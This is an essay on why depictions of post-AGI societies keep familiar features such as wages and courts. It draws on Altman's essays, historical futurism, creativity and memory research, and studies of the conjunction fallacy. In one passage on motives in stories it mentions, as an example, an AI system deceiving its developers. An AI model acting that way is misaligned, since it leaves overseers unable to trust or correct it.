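# Biases toward the familiar in imagined post-AGI worlds

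## What a bias toward the familiar is, and how it can be shown

People who describe the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to keep much of their own world in it. AGI is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as humans do. A writer may assume that AGI exists and still show people living on salaries, voting every four years and waiting months for a court to rule. There may be good reasons to keep each of these features, but writers show a bias toward the familiar when they systematically carry features of their own world into an imagined one without a reason.

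Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short essay in June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), that is a convenient example. Its title refers to the technological singularity, a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. Fortune (2026), revisiting the essay, credits Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with helping to popularise the term. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045.

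Much changes in the world Altman describes. In the 2030s intelligence and energy become abundant. People may have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then dig up minerals, drive trucks, run factories and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. AI speeds up AI research, perhaps doing a decade's work in a year or a month. By 2035 humanity might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting on space colonization the next, and some people will probably "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces.

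Much also stays the same in Altman's imagined future. People love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Experts still do better than novices if they adopt the new tools. Whole classes of jobs disappear, but people find new things to do and to want. Society sets broad limits on how everyone uses the technology, and the social contract changes gradually. Altman even hopes that people a thousand years from now will have jobs that would look fake to us but feel important to them.

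Altman argues for some of this. He says human jobs will last because people naturally care about other people and care very little about machines, and he cites the industrial revolution as a precedent for finding new work. He offers much less support for the idea that society will go on setting the bounds, saying only that society is resilient and adapts quickly. The difference matters because readers can examine and reject a familiar feature when it comes with an argument. *Three Observations*, another of his essays, gives a similar list (falling in love, fighting online, hiking) but limits it to the short run, which makes it far easier to accept.

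### Forecasts, stories, hopes and models

A post-AGI world is an imagined society in which AGI exists and is widely used. A depiction here means any concrete portrayal of a future, whether in a story, an essay or an economic model. A scenario is a depiction of a course of events that its author presents as possible, with or without a stated probability. Many depictions add AGI to a world otherwise like today's, although much may change before AGI arrives.

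Whether a familiar feature is a fault depends partly on the purpose of the depiction. A forecaster claims that something will probably happen, and so must justify every feature the forecast relies on. A storyteller makes no such claim. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, the science fiction writer Ken Liu (2026) quotes the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's view that science fiction describes and does not predict, and he adds that the opposite view persists because enough of her colleagues have embraced the role of prophet. An economist may deliberately hold property law or consumer tastes fixed in a model to isolate the effect of automation on wages. This simplification becomes a bias only when the economist or a reader forgets that it is an assumption.

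A bias toward the familiar is harder to show in hopes than in forecasts, because nobody can refute a hope by waiting for a date. We can still ask which present-day institutions a hope depends on and whether they would still work in the imagined world. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts proposed good outcomes into rough clusters and finds that most describe an end state and skip the dangerous period before it. One cluster depends on everyone having the right to leave a community whose values they reject. That right needs the backing of courts, treaties or constitutions, and the proposals don't make clear what could do the job of a court when some parties are vastly more capable than others.

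*The Gentle Singularity* is several of these at once. It gives dated expectations (robots doing real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027), states a hope about future jobs, and has a public to reassure. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), published soon afterward in James Pethokoukis's newsletter Faster, Please!, treats the essay as a serious piece meant both to inform and to persuade, beginning with a title that makes superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) sound manageable. So when Altman keeps a familiar feature, he may have failed to imagine it changing, or he may want to calm people.

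### The recurring distortions

Six distortions recur in depictions of the future. An author may add new machines to a society that is otherwise the present one. Institutions such as firms, states and money may carry on unchanged after the conditions that made them useful have gone. Change may run at the pace of human meetings, elections and retraining, even where machines do the work. Ordinary humans may stay at the centre of events in a world full of more capable minds. One culture's habits and values, generally the author's own, may be treated as everybody's. Finally, authors and readers may mistake detail for likelihood, and believe a future more firmly because it is richly described. This last distortion is an error about probability, while the other five concern content, but it may also favour the familiar, since familiar detail is probably the easiest to supply.

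Of these biases, imagining present society plus gadgets is the easiest to see in old pictures. In 1899 a group of French artists led by Jean-Marc Côté drew a series of cards, *En l'an 2000*, showing life a century ahead. Hardly anyone saw them until Isaac Asimov published a set in 1986. Liu describes firemen on bat wings rescuing a mother and baby, and a machine that hatches eggs at one end and fattens the chicks at the other. In another card, schoolchildren sit in neat rows under wired helmets while a machine grinds books into knowledge. Another pupil turns the crank while the schoolmaster watches. There is also a robot that cleans the floor while a woman holds its tether. The artists added machines but kept the rows of pupils, the schoolmaster and the chores. Liu notes the blind spots about race, class, gender and colonialism, and the artists' confidence that Paris fashion had reached its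 peak. He also grants that the cards are playful and that their public may not have taken them as predictions, though he thinks the machinery shows too much care for them to be just a joke.

The American cartoon *The Jetsons* followed the same pattern sixty years later. It first aired on September 23, 1962, and ran for 24 episodes, yet Smithsonian magazine's *50 Years of the Jetsons* (2012) ranks it as the most important piece of twentieth-century futurism. The family has a robot maid and a flat high above the ground. Matt Novak, who studies past visions of the future, told the American public radio network PRI (2013) that the show was "just projecting the 1962 family into the future". In the clip that accompanies his comments in BackStory's *Segment from The Future Then*, George complains that his wife could once punch out a breakfast like his mother's and is now all thumbs. Cooking now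 means pressing buttons, but it is still the wife's job. Novak also calls the show a parody of 1950s futurism, though, and a parody needs a family that its audience will recognise. The show is therefore better evidence of what Americans in 1962 found natural enough to joke about than of what they expected.

Asimov explained the pattern in his 1953 essay "Social Science Fiction". He imagined three writers of the late nineteenth century, each with the idea of the automobile. The All The Tropes wiki page *Asimov's Three Kinds of Science Fiction* reproduces the passages. Writer X explains the engine and the inventor's struggles, and ends with the car going twenty miles an hour, perhaps beating a horse in a race. Writer Y has crooks kidnap the inventor's daughter so that the hero can rescue her by car. Writer Z begins in a society where cars are already everywhere, which therefore has an oil industry,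 paved highways, spreading suburbs and many road deaths. X and Y add one car to the world they live in, while Z asks what happens when everyone owns one. Answering that takes several more steps, because effects such as traffic jams don't follow from a single car.

Asimov concluded that anyone in 1880 could have predicted the automobile, but that the traffic problem was very hard to foresee. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traced this remark and two later ones like it. Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. The editor Gardner Dozois wrote in 1972 that most science fiction can predict the car and some can predict the drive-in cinema, but almost none can predict the drive-in's effect on teenagers.

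These are the impressions of well-read men looking back, and none is based on a count. There are also exceptions, such as H. G. Wells, who foresaw some of the car's effects on where people live as early as 1901. The car itself was harder to predict than Asimov suggests. The general idea of a horseless carriage was easy to come up with in 1880, but it was hard to tell what would power it. Around the time of the French cards, by Liu's figures, about 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on gasoline, so a sensible observer would have bet on steam or electricity.

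The contrast between machine and society still holds in a weaker form, and Altman's essay is an example. He describes the robots' work step by step, from the mine to the chip plant. When he turns to government, he writes that a richer world will be able to entertain policy ideas it never could before, but he does not name one.

### Three ways to show a bias

A familiar feature in a depiction does not by itself show that the author was biased toward the familiar. Three kinds of evidence can make a stronger case, but none is conclusive.

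The simplest evidence is a forecast that proved wrong when its date arrived. Old postcards imagining the year 2000, for example, showed Parisians dressed as they were in 1899. We can identify such an error without any theory of how people imagine things. But an error does not establish bias, because unbiased forecasters also make mistakes, and a bias is a lean in one direction across many forecasts. Old postcards are poor material for measuring that lean, because people collect and reprint the ones that now look funny and overlook what the artists were right to leave unchanged, such as firemen and schoolmasters with pupils in rows. A fair count would need forecasts selected by someone who didn't know how they turned out. No forecast date for a post-AGI world has arrived yet, so past failures can support only an argument by analogy.

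Readers can already check whether a familiar feature contradicts the author's own premises. Suppose an author states that machines do all labour better and more cheaply than people, and then shows people living on wages. Employers in that world have no commercial reason to hire a person. The author must therefore show that some work still needs humans, give another reason why somebody pays them, or remove the wages.

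The blogger Zvi makes this kind of criticism of Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He cannot see how one can expect capable robots within a few years and superintelligence by 2035, yet also expect people to keep doing roughly what they do now with better tools. He argues that earlier inventions opened up new work for humans by making them more capable, but an AI that surpasses people at everything would take the new work as well. He cites chess as evidence against the hope of humans merging with machines. For a short while, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. He is equally doubtful about society setting the bounds, and asks what "society" means once the most capable agents are AIs.

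But the contradiction is not strict. Zvi himself makes an exception for things that only count if a human does them, and chess is again the example, since people still want to watch two humans play. When Altman claims that people care about people, he is trying to extend that exception to a whole economy, but he does not work out whether it extends that far. Zvi has shown that a step is missing, not that the step is impossible. Even a strict contradiction would prove only that the premises and the feature cannot all be true together, and the mistake could be either the wages or the full automation. Nor would it show why the author made the mistake. Zvi suspects a motive, reading much of the essay as a plea not to regulate, and he grants that it can be prudent to keep quiet about policies that would draw attacks before anyone needs them.

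To separate the effect of imagination from motives such as caution, a researcher can ask people to invent a society as different from their own as they can, and see what they keep. If most of them still include money, marriage and police, and can't give a reason when asked, caution doesn't explain the result, because the task gave them no reason to be cautious. With a comparison group and a count of what people keep, this is the best evidence that a tendency exists and that it comes from how people imagine. It proves nothing about the future, because money may well outlast AGI even if people struggle to imagine a society without it. It is also uncertain how closely an hour-long exercise resembles the work of someone who spends months on a scenario and has colleagues to object.

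None of these methods alone shows both that a feature is wrong and that a bias put it there. A familiar feature may also simply be a correct prediction. Zvi mocks the line about families and lakes on the grounds that people did all those things in 1000 BCE and very likely in 100,000 BCE, so the line says little more than that people will be alive. That is a fair complaint, but the long history of these habits is also the best available reason to think the line true, at least if people survive, since the habits lasted through the arrival of farming, writing and steam. Living on a wage is far more recent, and it depends on employers needing human work, which AGI would put in doubt. For any familiar feature, it is useful to ask what sustains it and whether AGI removes that.

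Imagining more change doesn't guarantee a more accurate prediction either. One of the French cards shows a barber's shop where a many-armed machine grooms the customers while an operator works the levers. Barbers still cut hair by hand in 2000, so the card would have been more accurate if the artists had drawn the barber's shop of their own day.

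## How the mind builds imagined worlds from known ones

The artist who drew the mechanical barber's shop seems to have started with an ordinary shop and replaced the barber's hands. Psychologists have found that people often invent things this way, by recalling a known example of the kind of thing they want, changing a few of its properties and keeping the rest. Kujundzic, in *The Role of Mental Variation in Cognitive Science*, describes this as mentally varying some parts of a structure while holding others constant, and thinks people mostly do it without noticing.

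If so, a feature can survive without anyone choosing to keep it. Suppose a novelist wants to invent a court run by AI. She thinks of a court she knows and replaces the judge with a machine. That is her only decision, so the new court still has two opposing sides, a hearing and a verdict. There may be good reasons to keep the hearing, but she never had to think of any because it was already part of the court she started from.

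Thomas Ward, a psychologist then at Texas A&M University, called this tendency structured imagination. The term means that newly invented things keep the typical properties of known things in the same category. To explain it, he proposed a "path of least resistance" model, in which people inventing an animal usually start from the specific example that comes to mind most readily, such as a dog, rather than from the general idea of an animal. Settling quickly on a starting point saves some of the effort of inventing. Ward claimed only that this approach is the most common, not that people have to work this way.

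### Animals from other planets

In Ward's first study, as Kujundzic recounts it, fifty college students imagined a planet similar to Earth in size, terrain and climate and drew an animal that lived there. They also answered questions about its diet, habitat, senses and limbs. A large majority drew a creature whose left and right sides matched, with at least one major sense organ and one major kind of limb. The students gave different species different shapes, but usually changed only the size when they drew a second member of the same species.

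Animals on a planet so like Earth could reasonably resemble Earth animals, so in further experiments, published in 1994, Ward described a planet very different from Earth. He also asked some students to go beyond their wildest imagination. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) reports that the students still drew symmetrical creatures with senses and limbs. Ward found the same tendency in the aliens of science fiction writers, so it isn't just a habit of students with little time or practice. The writers' aliens are weaker evidence about imagination itself, though, because a published alien has to make sense to readers, and a writer may have kept its eyes for that reason.

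In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) tested whether students imagine Earth-like creatures simply because they don't understand how strange they are allowed to be. They told some students to make creatures as different from Earth animals as they could, and gave a control group no special instructions. Both groups were highly and equally likely to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. The instruction mainly led students to vary the number of eyes, legs and so on much more.

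Ward and Sifonis also asked some of their 105 students to imagine things that might live on another planet, without at first asking for a drawing or limiting them to animals. These students were significantly more likely to leave out standard senses and limbs, so the word "animal" had been limiting what people imagined. But 75% of them still imagined creatures with both.

Most of this research used American students. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, gave a similar task to an English writing class in Japan and got 25 complete answers. Eyes appeared on 88% of the imagined creatures and legs on 72%. About a fifth had an unusual body, such as a balloon or a chocolate bar, but the chocolate bar had eyes, arms and legs. The study adds only a little evidence because it had few students and no comparison group, but its results are consistent with the earlier research.

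### Why the first example wins

These results fit the idea that people start from known animals, but they don't show which animals they choose or why. Ward's group investigated this in experiments published in 2002. They asked 30 students to list the first 20 animals that came to mind, to measure how readily people think of each animal. Another 71 students then drew creatures from a very different planet and afterwards wrote down what had influenced them. Of these, 45 (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal. Only 19% of the statements mentioned other influences such as science fiction books and films.

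The animals that students listed most often and earliest were also the ones that others most often based their creatures on. Excluding humans, the correlation was about 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. Humans were an exception. Only one student in 30 listed them as an animal, but 12 of the 71 based their creature on them, more than on any other species. People borrow even more of the human form when they imagine aliens as intelligent.

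How easily an animal comes to mind might only reflect some other quality, such as how typical it is. So the researchers had more students rate the animals for typicality, familiarity, how common they are and three other qualities. Typicality had almost no relation to use. Familiarity had some, but it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how easily an animal came to mind. How easily an animal came to mind still predicted use after they controlled for all six ratings.

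An experiment with tools comes closer to the problem of imagining a changed society because it added a premise that should have made familiar examples useless. Ward's group asked 135 students to invent a tool for intelligent extraterrestrials and told about half of them that the creatures had no arms, legs or other limbs. Human tools are made for hands, yet 72% of these students reported relying on specific Earth tools, compared with 64% of the other students, a difference too small to be meaningful. They adapted those tools. Only 23% included a handle, compared with 73% of the others, while 39% added a mouthpiece and 20% a harness.

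The students noticed the new premise and worked out one consequence, that the creature couldn't hold the tool, but they seldom asked whether a creature without limbs would want a hammer. Similarly, an author who assumes that machines do all the work may look for a new way to pay people before asking whether anyone would still be paying them. The experiment makes that mistake easier to understand, but it doesn't show that authors make it.

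In a third task, inventing a fruit, some instructions weakened the tendency but did not remove it. With no special instructions, 66% of the students relied on a known fruit, such as an apple. Asking students to be as creative as possible lowered this only to 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling them to let their imagination run wild, and that they needn't stick to known fruit, lowered it to 48%.

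### What the model leaves out

About a third of the students in the 2002 experiments named no specific source, and their inventions were more original. In the animal task, they scored 4.34 on a seven-point scale of difference from Earth animals, against 3.18 for students who named one. But their animals were just as likely to have eyes, limbs and symmetry. Either these students had a particular animal in mind and didn't report it, or their general knowledge of animals was enough to supply the basic features.

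This suggests that an author imagining a society could avoid copying any particular government and still assume that there must be a government. Removing the obvious model would make the imagined society more original but leave its most basic assumptions unchanged.

Some inventions also have more than one source. One of Birdsell's students drew an inhabitant of a planet 98% covered in water by crossing a cat with a fish, and gave it very long whiskers for detecting the tide. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, point out that such creatures are a problem for Ward's view, since they don't come from any single familiar thing. Mixing sources can evidently produce something new, but Shen and Gil argue that people still build hybrids according to a few abstract patterns, involving things like parts, symmetry and orientation in space.

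A more awkward objection is that the wording of the experiments prompts familiar answers. The instruction "draw an animal" already brings dogs and cats to mind. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* describes an attempt to avoid this by showing people a set of abstract shapes and asking for another member of the set. The researchers expected that adding an odd shape to the set would make the answers more imaginative. It did not, but having people explain their thinking before and during the task did. Ward and Sifonis's looser task had already shown that the objection has some force against the animal studies. It has less force for depictions of the future, because a person who sets out to describe "the economy after AGI" also starts with a familiar category.

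### Knowing what to avoid

Experiments on copying suggest that authors who know about the tendency may not be able to avoid it just by watching for it, at least in quick work. In one study, students saw three example creatures that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. These features became much more common in the students' own drawings, even though the instructions said not to copy them. In another study, groups suggested ways to improve their university or reduce traffic accidents. A week later, the members had to produce ideas that nobody had offered before, but about 20% of these "new" ideas came from the first session. The same people rarely made this mistake when they only had to say which ideas on a list were old, so they had the information they needed but didn't use it while inventing.

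Marsh and colleagues showed the same thing with made-up words. In four experiments with 332 participants, they taught people invented names for familiar things. The names in each category followed hidden spelling rules. Every fruit, for instance, had a one-syllable, three-letter name ending in D. Participants then made up their own names, with a clear instruction not to use any aspect of the examples. Their names tended to follow the rules anyway, even though participants could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

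The participants in the first of these experiments had one minute to invent two words. Someone writing a scenario has months and can reread a draft with a list of suspect features in hand, which is closer to the recognition task that people did well. So the experiments are mainly evidence about first drafts. They also concern features that people had just learned, and it may be harder to list the features of a society one has lived in since birth. (There is some evidence that instructions to think in abstract terms, about what a creature would need, produce more original results.)

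### From invented objects to imagined events

Psychologists have studied how people imagine future events mostly through events in people's own lives. Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which says that people remember an event by rebuilding it from stored details rather than replaying a recording, and that they can recombine details from several events to imagine one that hasn't happened. Marchetti (2014), in *Attention and working memory*, summarises some of the support for this. Remembering and imagining the future engage similar regions of the brain, and damage to those regions impairs both. People asked to imagine a future event from a cue word tend to place themselves in familiar settings with familiar people.

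*Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments in which participants imagined future events that combined people, places and objects from their own memories. These experiments show that people can build new events out of old details, but they can't show that people prefer old details, because the experimenters chose the material.

The same review gives a reason why familiar futures might persist once imagined. People were more likely to remember an imagined event later if it was detailed, plausible and involved familiar elements, especially familiar people. They also remembered more about plans for something familiar, such as a dinner party, than about plans for a trip to Antarctica. An author who imagines ten possible futures might therefore forget the strangest ones first. But an author can write ideas down, and most of these tests took place only minutes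 after the imagining, with a few a day later.

Nobody has memories of living with AGI, so people who imagine a post-AGI world must draw partly on general knowledge. Irish and Piguet (2013), in *The Pivotal Role of Semantic Memory in Remembering the Past*, argue that general knowledge is essential even for imagining one's own future. They compare Alzheimer's disease, which first damages memory for particular events, with semantic dementia, which destroys general knowledge. They conclude that general knowledge provides schemas, which are outlines of how a kind of situation normally goes, and that people fit the details into these. A schema for a job includes an employer and pay, so someone who imagines a job in 2050 will probably include both without needing to remember any particular job.

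All this research concerns personal futures. Much less has been done on how people imagine the future of a nation or a society, but it suggests that this is a partly different ability. Stanley Klein, Elizabeth Loftus and John Kihlstrom studied D.B., a man with severe amnesia who could not say what he might do or experience in the future but could still name problems that the world might face. Although he is only one patient, his case shows that someone can think about a public future without being able to imagine personal scenes.

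When Sushmita Shrikanth, Piotr Szpunar and Karl Szpunar asked people what excited and worried them, the answers were also mostly positive about their own futures and mostly negative about their country's. We therefore can't assume that a finding about personal futures also holds for societies. People may well imagine both by recombining what they already know, since they have nothing else to work with, but a claim that general is almost bound to be true. The memory research doesn't answer the more useful question of which parts of a society people keep.

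### The end-of-history illusion

People may also imagine familiar futures because they underestimate how much they themselves will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages believe they have changed a good deal in the past but will change relatively little in the future, a pattern the researchers called the end-of-history illusion.

More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part in the studies. The researchers asked some of them how their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and asked others to predict how theirs would change over the next ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both groups described the same decade of life. The predicted changes were consistently smaller than the remembered ones. In a separate study, people said they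 would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The predictions and the memories came from different people, and nobody followed the first group for ten years to check their predictions. A gap could therefore arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed, rather than because they underestimate how much they will change. For personality, the researchers compared the remembered changes with a long-running American survey that had measured the same people about a decade apart, and found a similar amount of change. This suggests the memories were roughly accurate, but a person's answers to two questionnaires ten years apart will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, so the survey may overstate real change.

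A forecast can also resemble the present because the forecaster expects change but doesn't know its direction. Suppose a woman is sure that she will change but has no idea whether she will become more or less outgoing. If she has to give one prediction, her present score is the sensible answer, even though it looks like a prediction of no change. Similarly, someone who doubts that the present form of government will last may still describe it in a forecast, because no particular replacement seems more likely. Such a forecast is a reasonable best guess, and it misleads only if the author or the reader takes it as a sign that government will stay the same.

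Even if the illusion is entirely real, it concerns a person's own character and tastes. An author who expects to want the same things in 2045 may be inclined to imagine that everyone else will want them too, but the studies didn't test whether this happens.

### When the picture goes dark

There may also be a limit to how far ahead people can picture anything. In a study published in 2006, Bruce Tonn, Angela Hemrick and Fred Conrad surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online about the future. The word "future" made respondents think of a time 15 years away on average, with a median of 10. The researchers found that respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark" about 15 to 20 years ahead.

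The respondents chose to take part and were reporting on their own imaginations, so the number shouldn't be taken as a fixed limit. A date is also a poor measure of strangeness. If AGI changed society greatly within five years, the result might be harder to picture than an uneventful 2060. Still, the survey raises the question of what authors do when they have to describe a future they can't picture.

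Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, helps explain how the mind builds imagined worlds. It holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones, whether the distance is in time, in space, between people or between the real and the merely possible. For a camping trip this weekend, people think about the tent and the matches, while for one months away they think about getting away from town. In one experiment, participants sorted the objects for an event such as a camping trip into groups. Those who imagined the trip as months away made fewer and broader groups than those who imagined it happening that weekend.

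The economist Robin Hanson applies this idea to thinking about the future, calling the two modes of thought "near" and "far". In far mode, he argues, people rely on a few broad categories and ideals, neglect practical details and trust simple theories too much. They ask whether a future society is free or equal, but not who repairs its machines. Hanson proposes thinking about distant futures in near mode, using ordinary social science to work out their practical details.

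The theory is compatible with a bias toward the familiar if people imagine a distant future in outline first and add details later. Otherwise, thinking in outline should lead them to leave out today's details instead of importing them. The outline "a prosperous society with capable machines" contains no wages or schoolrooms. But a writer who has to show a Tuesday morning in that society needs details, and the ones that come to mind most readily are from the present. This would also explain why a vision can sound radical in its summary and ordinary in its scenes. It is still a guess, because typical experiments on the theory compare next week with next year, and they measure how abstractly people think, not what they use to fill the gaps.

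### From a drawing to a society

The evidence is strongest for small inventions such as imagined animals, tools and fruit. Researchers have counted the features people keep, recorded the examples they start from and shown that people most often use the examples that come to mind most easily. Researchers have also shown that people imagine their personal futures using remembered details and familiar settings. The claim that people imagine whole societies by retrieving a known example, altering a few properties and keeping the rest is an inference from these results.

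The tendency may be stronger when people imagine societies than when they imagine animals. A society has far more parts than an animal, so an author who changes five of them leaves more untouched. The tool experiment also suggests that working out the consequences of a strange premise leaves people with less effort for questioning their starting point, and AGI would have a great many consequences. Finally, most people know thousands of kinds of animal by sight or from pictures but have lived in only one or two societies.

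Other differences suggest that this bias could be weaker in scenarios than in drawings. Scenario writers can study history and anthropology, which describe societies without wages, police or states. The parts of an imagined economy also depend on one another, so a careful writer who removes wages will soon have to ask how people get food. That question can expose assumptions that nobody would notice in a drawing of an alien, which doesn't have to work.

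Keeping familiar features isn't necessarily wrong, even in the animal task. Eyes have evolved independently many times on Earth because detecting light is useful in many ways of life, so an alien with eyes may be a sound guess. The students may not have thought of this when they drew eyes. The experiments show where their idea came from, but a biologist would have to judge whether it was a good one. Similarly, someone who keeps courts in a post-AGI world out of habit may turn out to be right if people and machines still have disputes that need a third party to settle.

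Researchers could test the inference about societies directly, and the science fiction task in *Instant Futures* is closer to such a test than drawing animals is. The task asks people who are not writers to imagine alternative near futures from a "What if?" question, and it allows comparisons between people and over time. To measure structured imagination in these stories, researchers would also need to ask participants which real societies they had in mind, as Ward's group did with animals, and check whether the institutions the stories keep are the ones other people list first.

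## Why detailed stories feel more likely than they are

When an author builds a future out of familiar parts, detail can mislead readers about how likely that future is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture, but also gives it another way to be wrong.

Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Whenever A and B both happen, A happens, so the pair can't be more probable than A alone. The probability of a chain of events is the probability of the first step times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given those before it. The first five have about a 33% chance of all coming true, and all ten have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely and may believe the whole story, although it is unlikely. For the whole story to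 have an even chance, each step would need to be about 93% likely.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people can commit it when making forecasts.

### Floods, invasions and motives

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Every flood that fits the second description also fits the first, yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

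That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high.

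No analyst saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. Readers of a scenario likewise have no shorter version to compare it with. The experiments don't show how common the error is, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it.

Tversky and Kahneman think that adding a Russian invasion of Poland to the scenario raised people's probability estimates because it supplied a cause for the diplomatic break. It is easier to judge how likely the break would be if Russia invaded than to judge how likely both events are together. The answer to the easier question is fairly high, and it pulls up the answer to the harder one.

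Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a mild-mannered, secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. 23% of students ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The version with the motive must be less probable, because it excludes killings for any other reason, such as revenge.

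In several problems like this, people judged an act more probable when given a motive that explained it reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't something they would have thought of anyway. Whether a motive explains an act or seems likely depends on what readers already know about people. In a story about AGI, a president's fear of falling behind a rival country needs no explanation, while an AI system's reason for deceiving its developers may take pages to explain. The author can also think of the president's fear more easily, for the reasons Ward's experiments on imagined animals suggest. Familiar details may therefore spread through depictions of the future because they are easy to write and believe. This is an inference, since Tversky and Kahneman's problems concerned the ordinary world of 1982.

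Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, propose that a future has more influence on institutions such as banks and governments when their members can easily imagine it. They also propose that familiarity can make some futures vivid and comfortable even when the evidence for them is uncertain. They offer this as a framework for research and did not run an experiment.

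### The same event in more words

A description can also make an event seem more likely without narrowing it. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so the wording can change how likely an event seems. They found that people judge an event more likely when its description lists more of its parts. For example, people give a higher probability to "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to "natural causes", though both cover the same deaths.

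People might reasonably take such a list as a hint that the researcher thinks these causes are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone number gives no information about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

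Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely. A scenario typically describes one course of events at length and leaves the alternatives unstated, so that course seems more likely both because it is detailed and because the alternatives are not.

But some details make an outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar (2022) notes that listing an outcome's causes generally makes it seem more likely, but cites a contrasting 2004 study in which Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people judged death from disease less likely when the list named atypical causes such as pneumonia and diabetes. People apparently judged the whole category by the weak examples listed. If the same holds for depictions of the future, strange details could make a post-AGI world less believable than a one-line summary would, while familiar details would make it more believable.

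### Imagining it makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even when no author supplies the details. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's wins and losses showed no such effect.

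Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined event, but this did not make it seem any more likely than imagining it alone did. He concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easy to picture, whether or not people have worked out its causes.

Koehler offered a different account in a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits what they know. This assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, in ways that favor the outcome over the alternatives. On this account, anyone who has to treat a hypothesis as true for a while will become more confident in it.

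Scenario writers spend months imagining a future in detail, so they may be more exposed to the effect than their readers. Imagining the same events repeatedly may add to it. In the brain-imaging study *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, participants rated future events they had imagined often as more detailed than those they had imagined less often (an average of 3.70 against 3.03) and more plausible (2.93 against 2.60). The increase in plausibility was modest and concerned events in people's own lives. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, which are closer to professional forecasting, political experts gave inflated probabilities after working through scenarios.

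If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can picture it, trying and failing to picture it should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, report that imagining an illness can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. A person who tries and fails to picture an economy without wages may therefore become more convinced that wages will last.

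### Futures borrowed from fiction

Some futures are easy to picture because people have seen them in films. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He calls this the good-story bias. He contrasts a film in which heroes fight off a robot invasion with one in which humanity suddenly dies out. Few people would enjoy watching the second film, but the future it shows may be much more probable.

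The good-story bias can make events feel familiar even if people know them only from stories. Most people in rich countries could describe a robot uprising, though nobody has lived through one. An imagined future can therefore differ greatly from the present and still come from the author's own culture.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a story would be a poor forecast even if we corrected for the things that make it exciting, because it can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, or admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to choose one weapon for the hero and one colour for the heroine's earrings. People then give all these choices a short name, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and discuss them as if they were a single claim.

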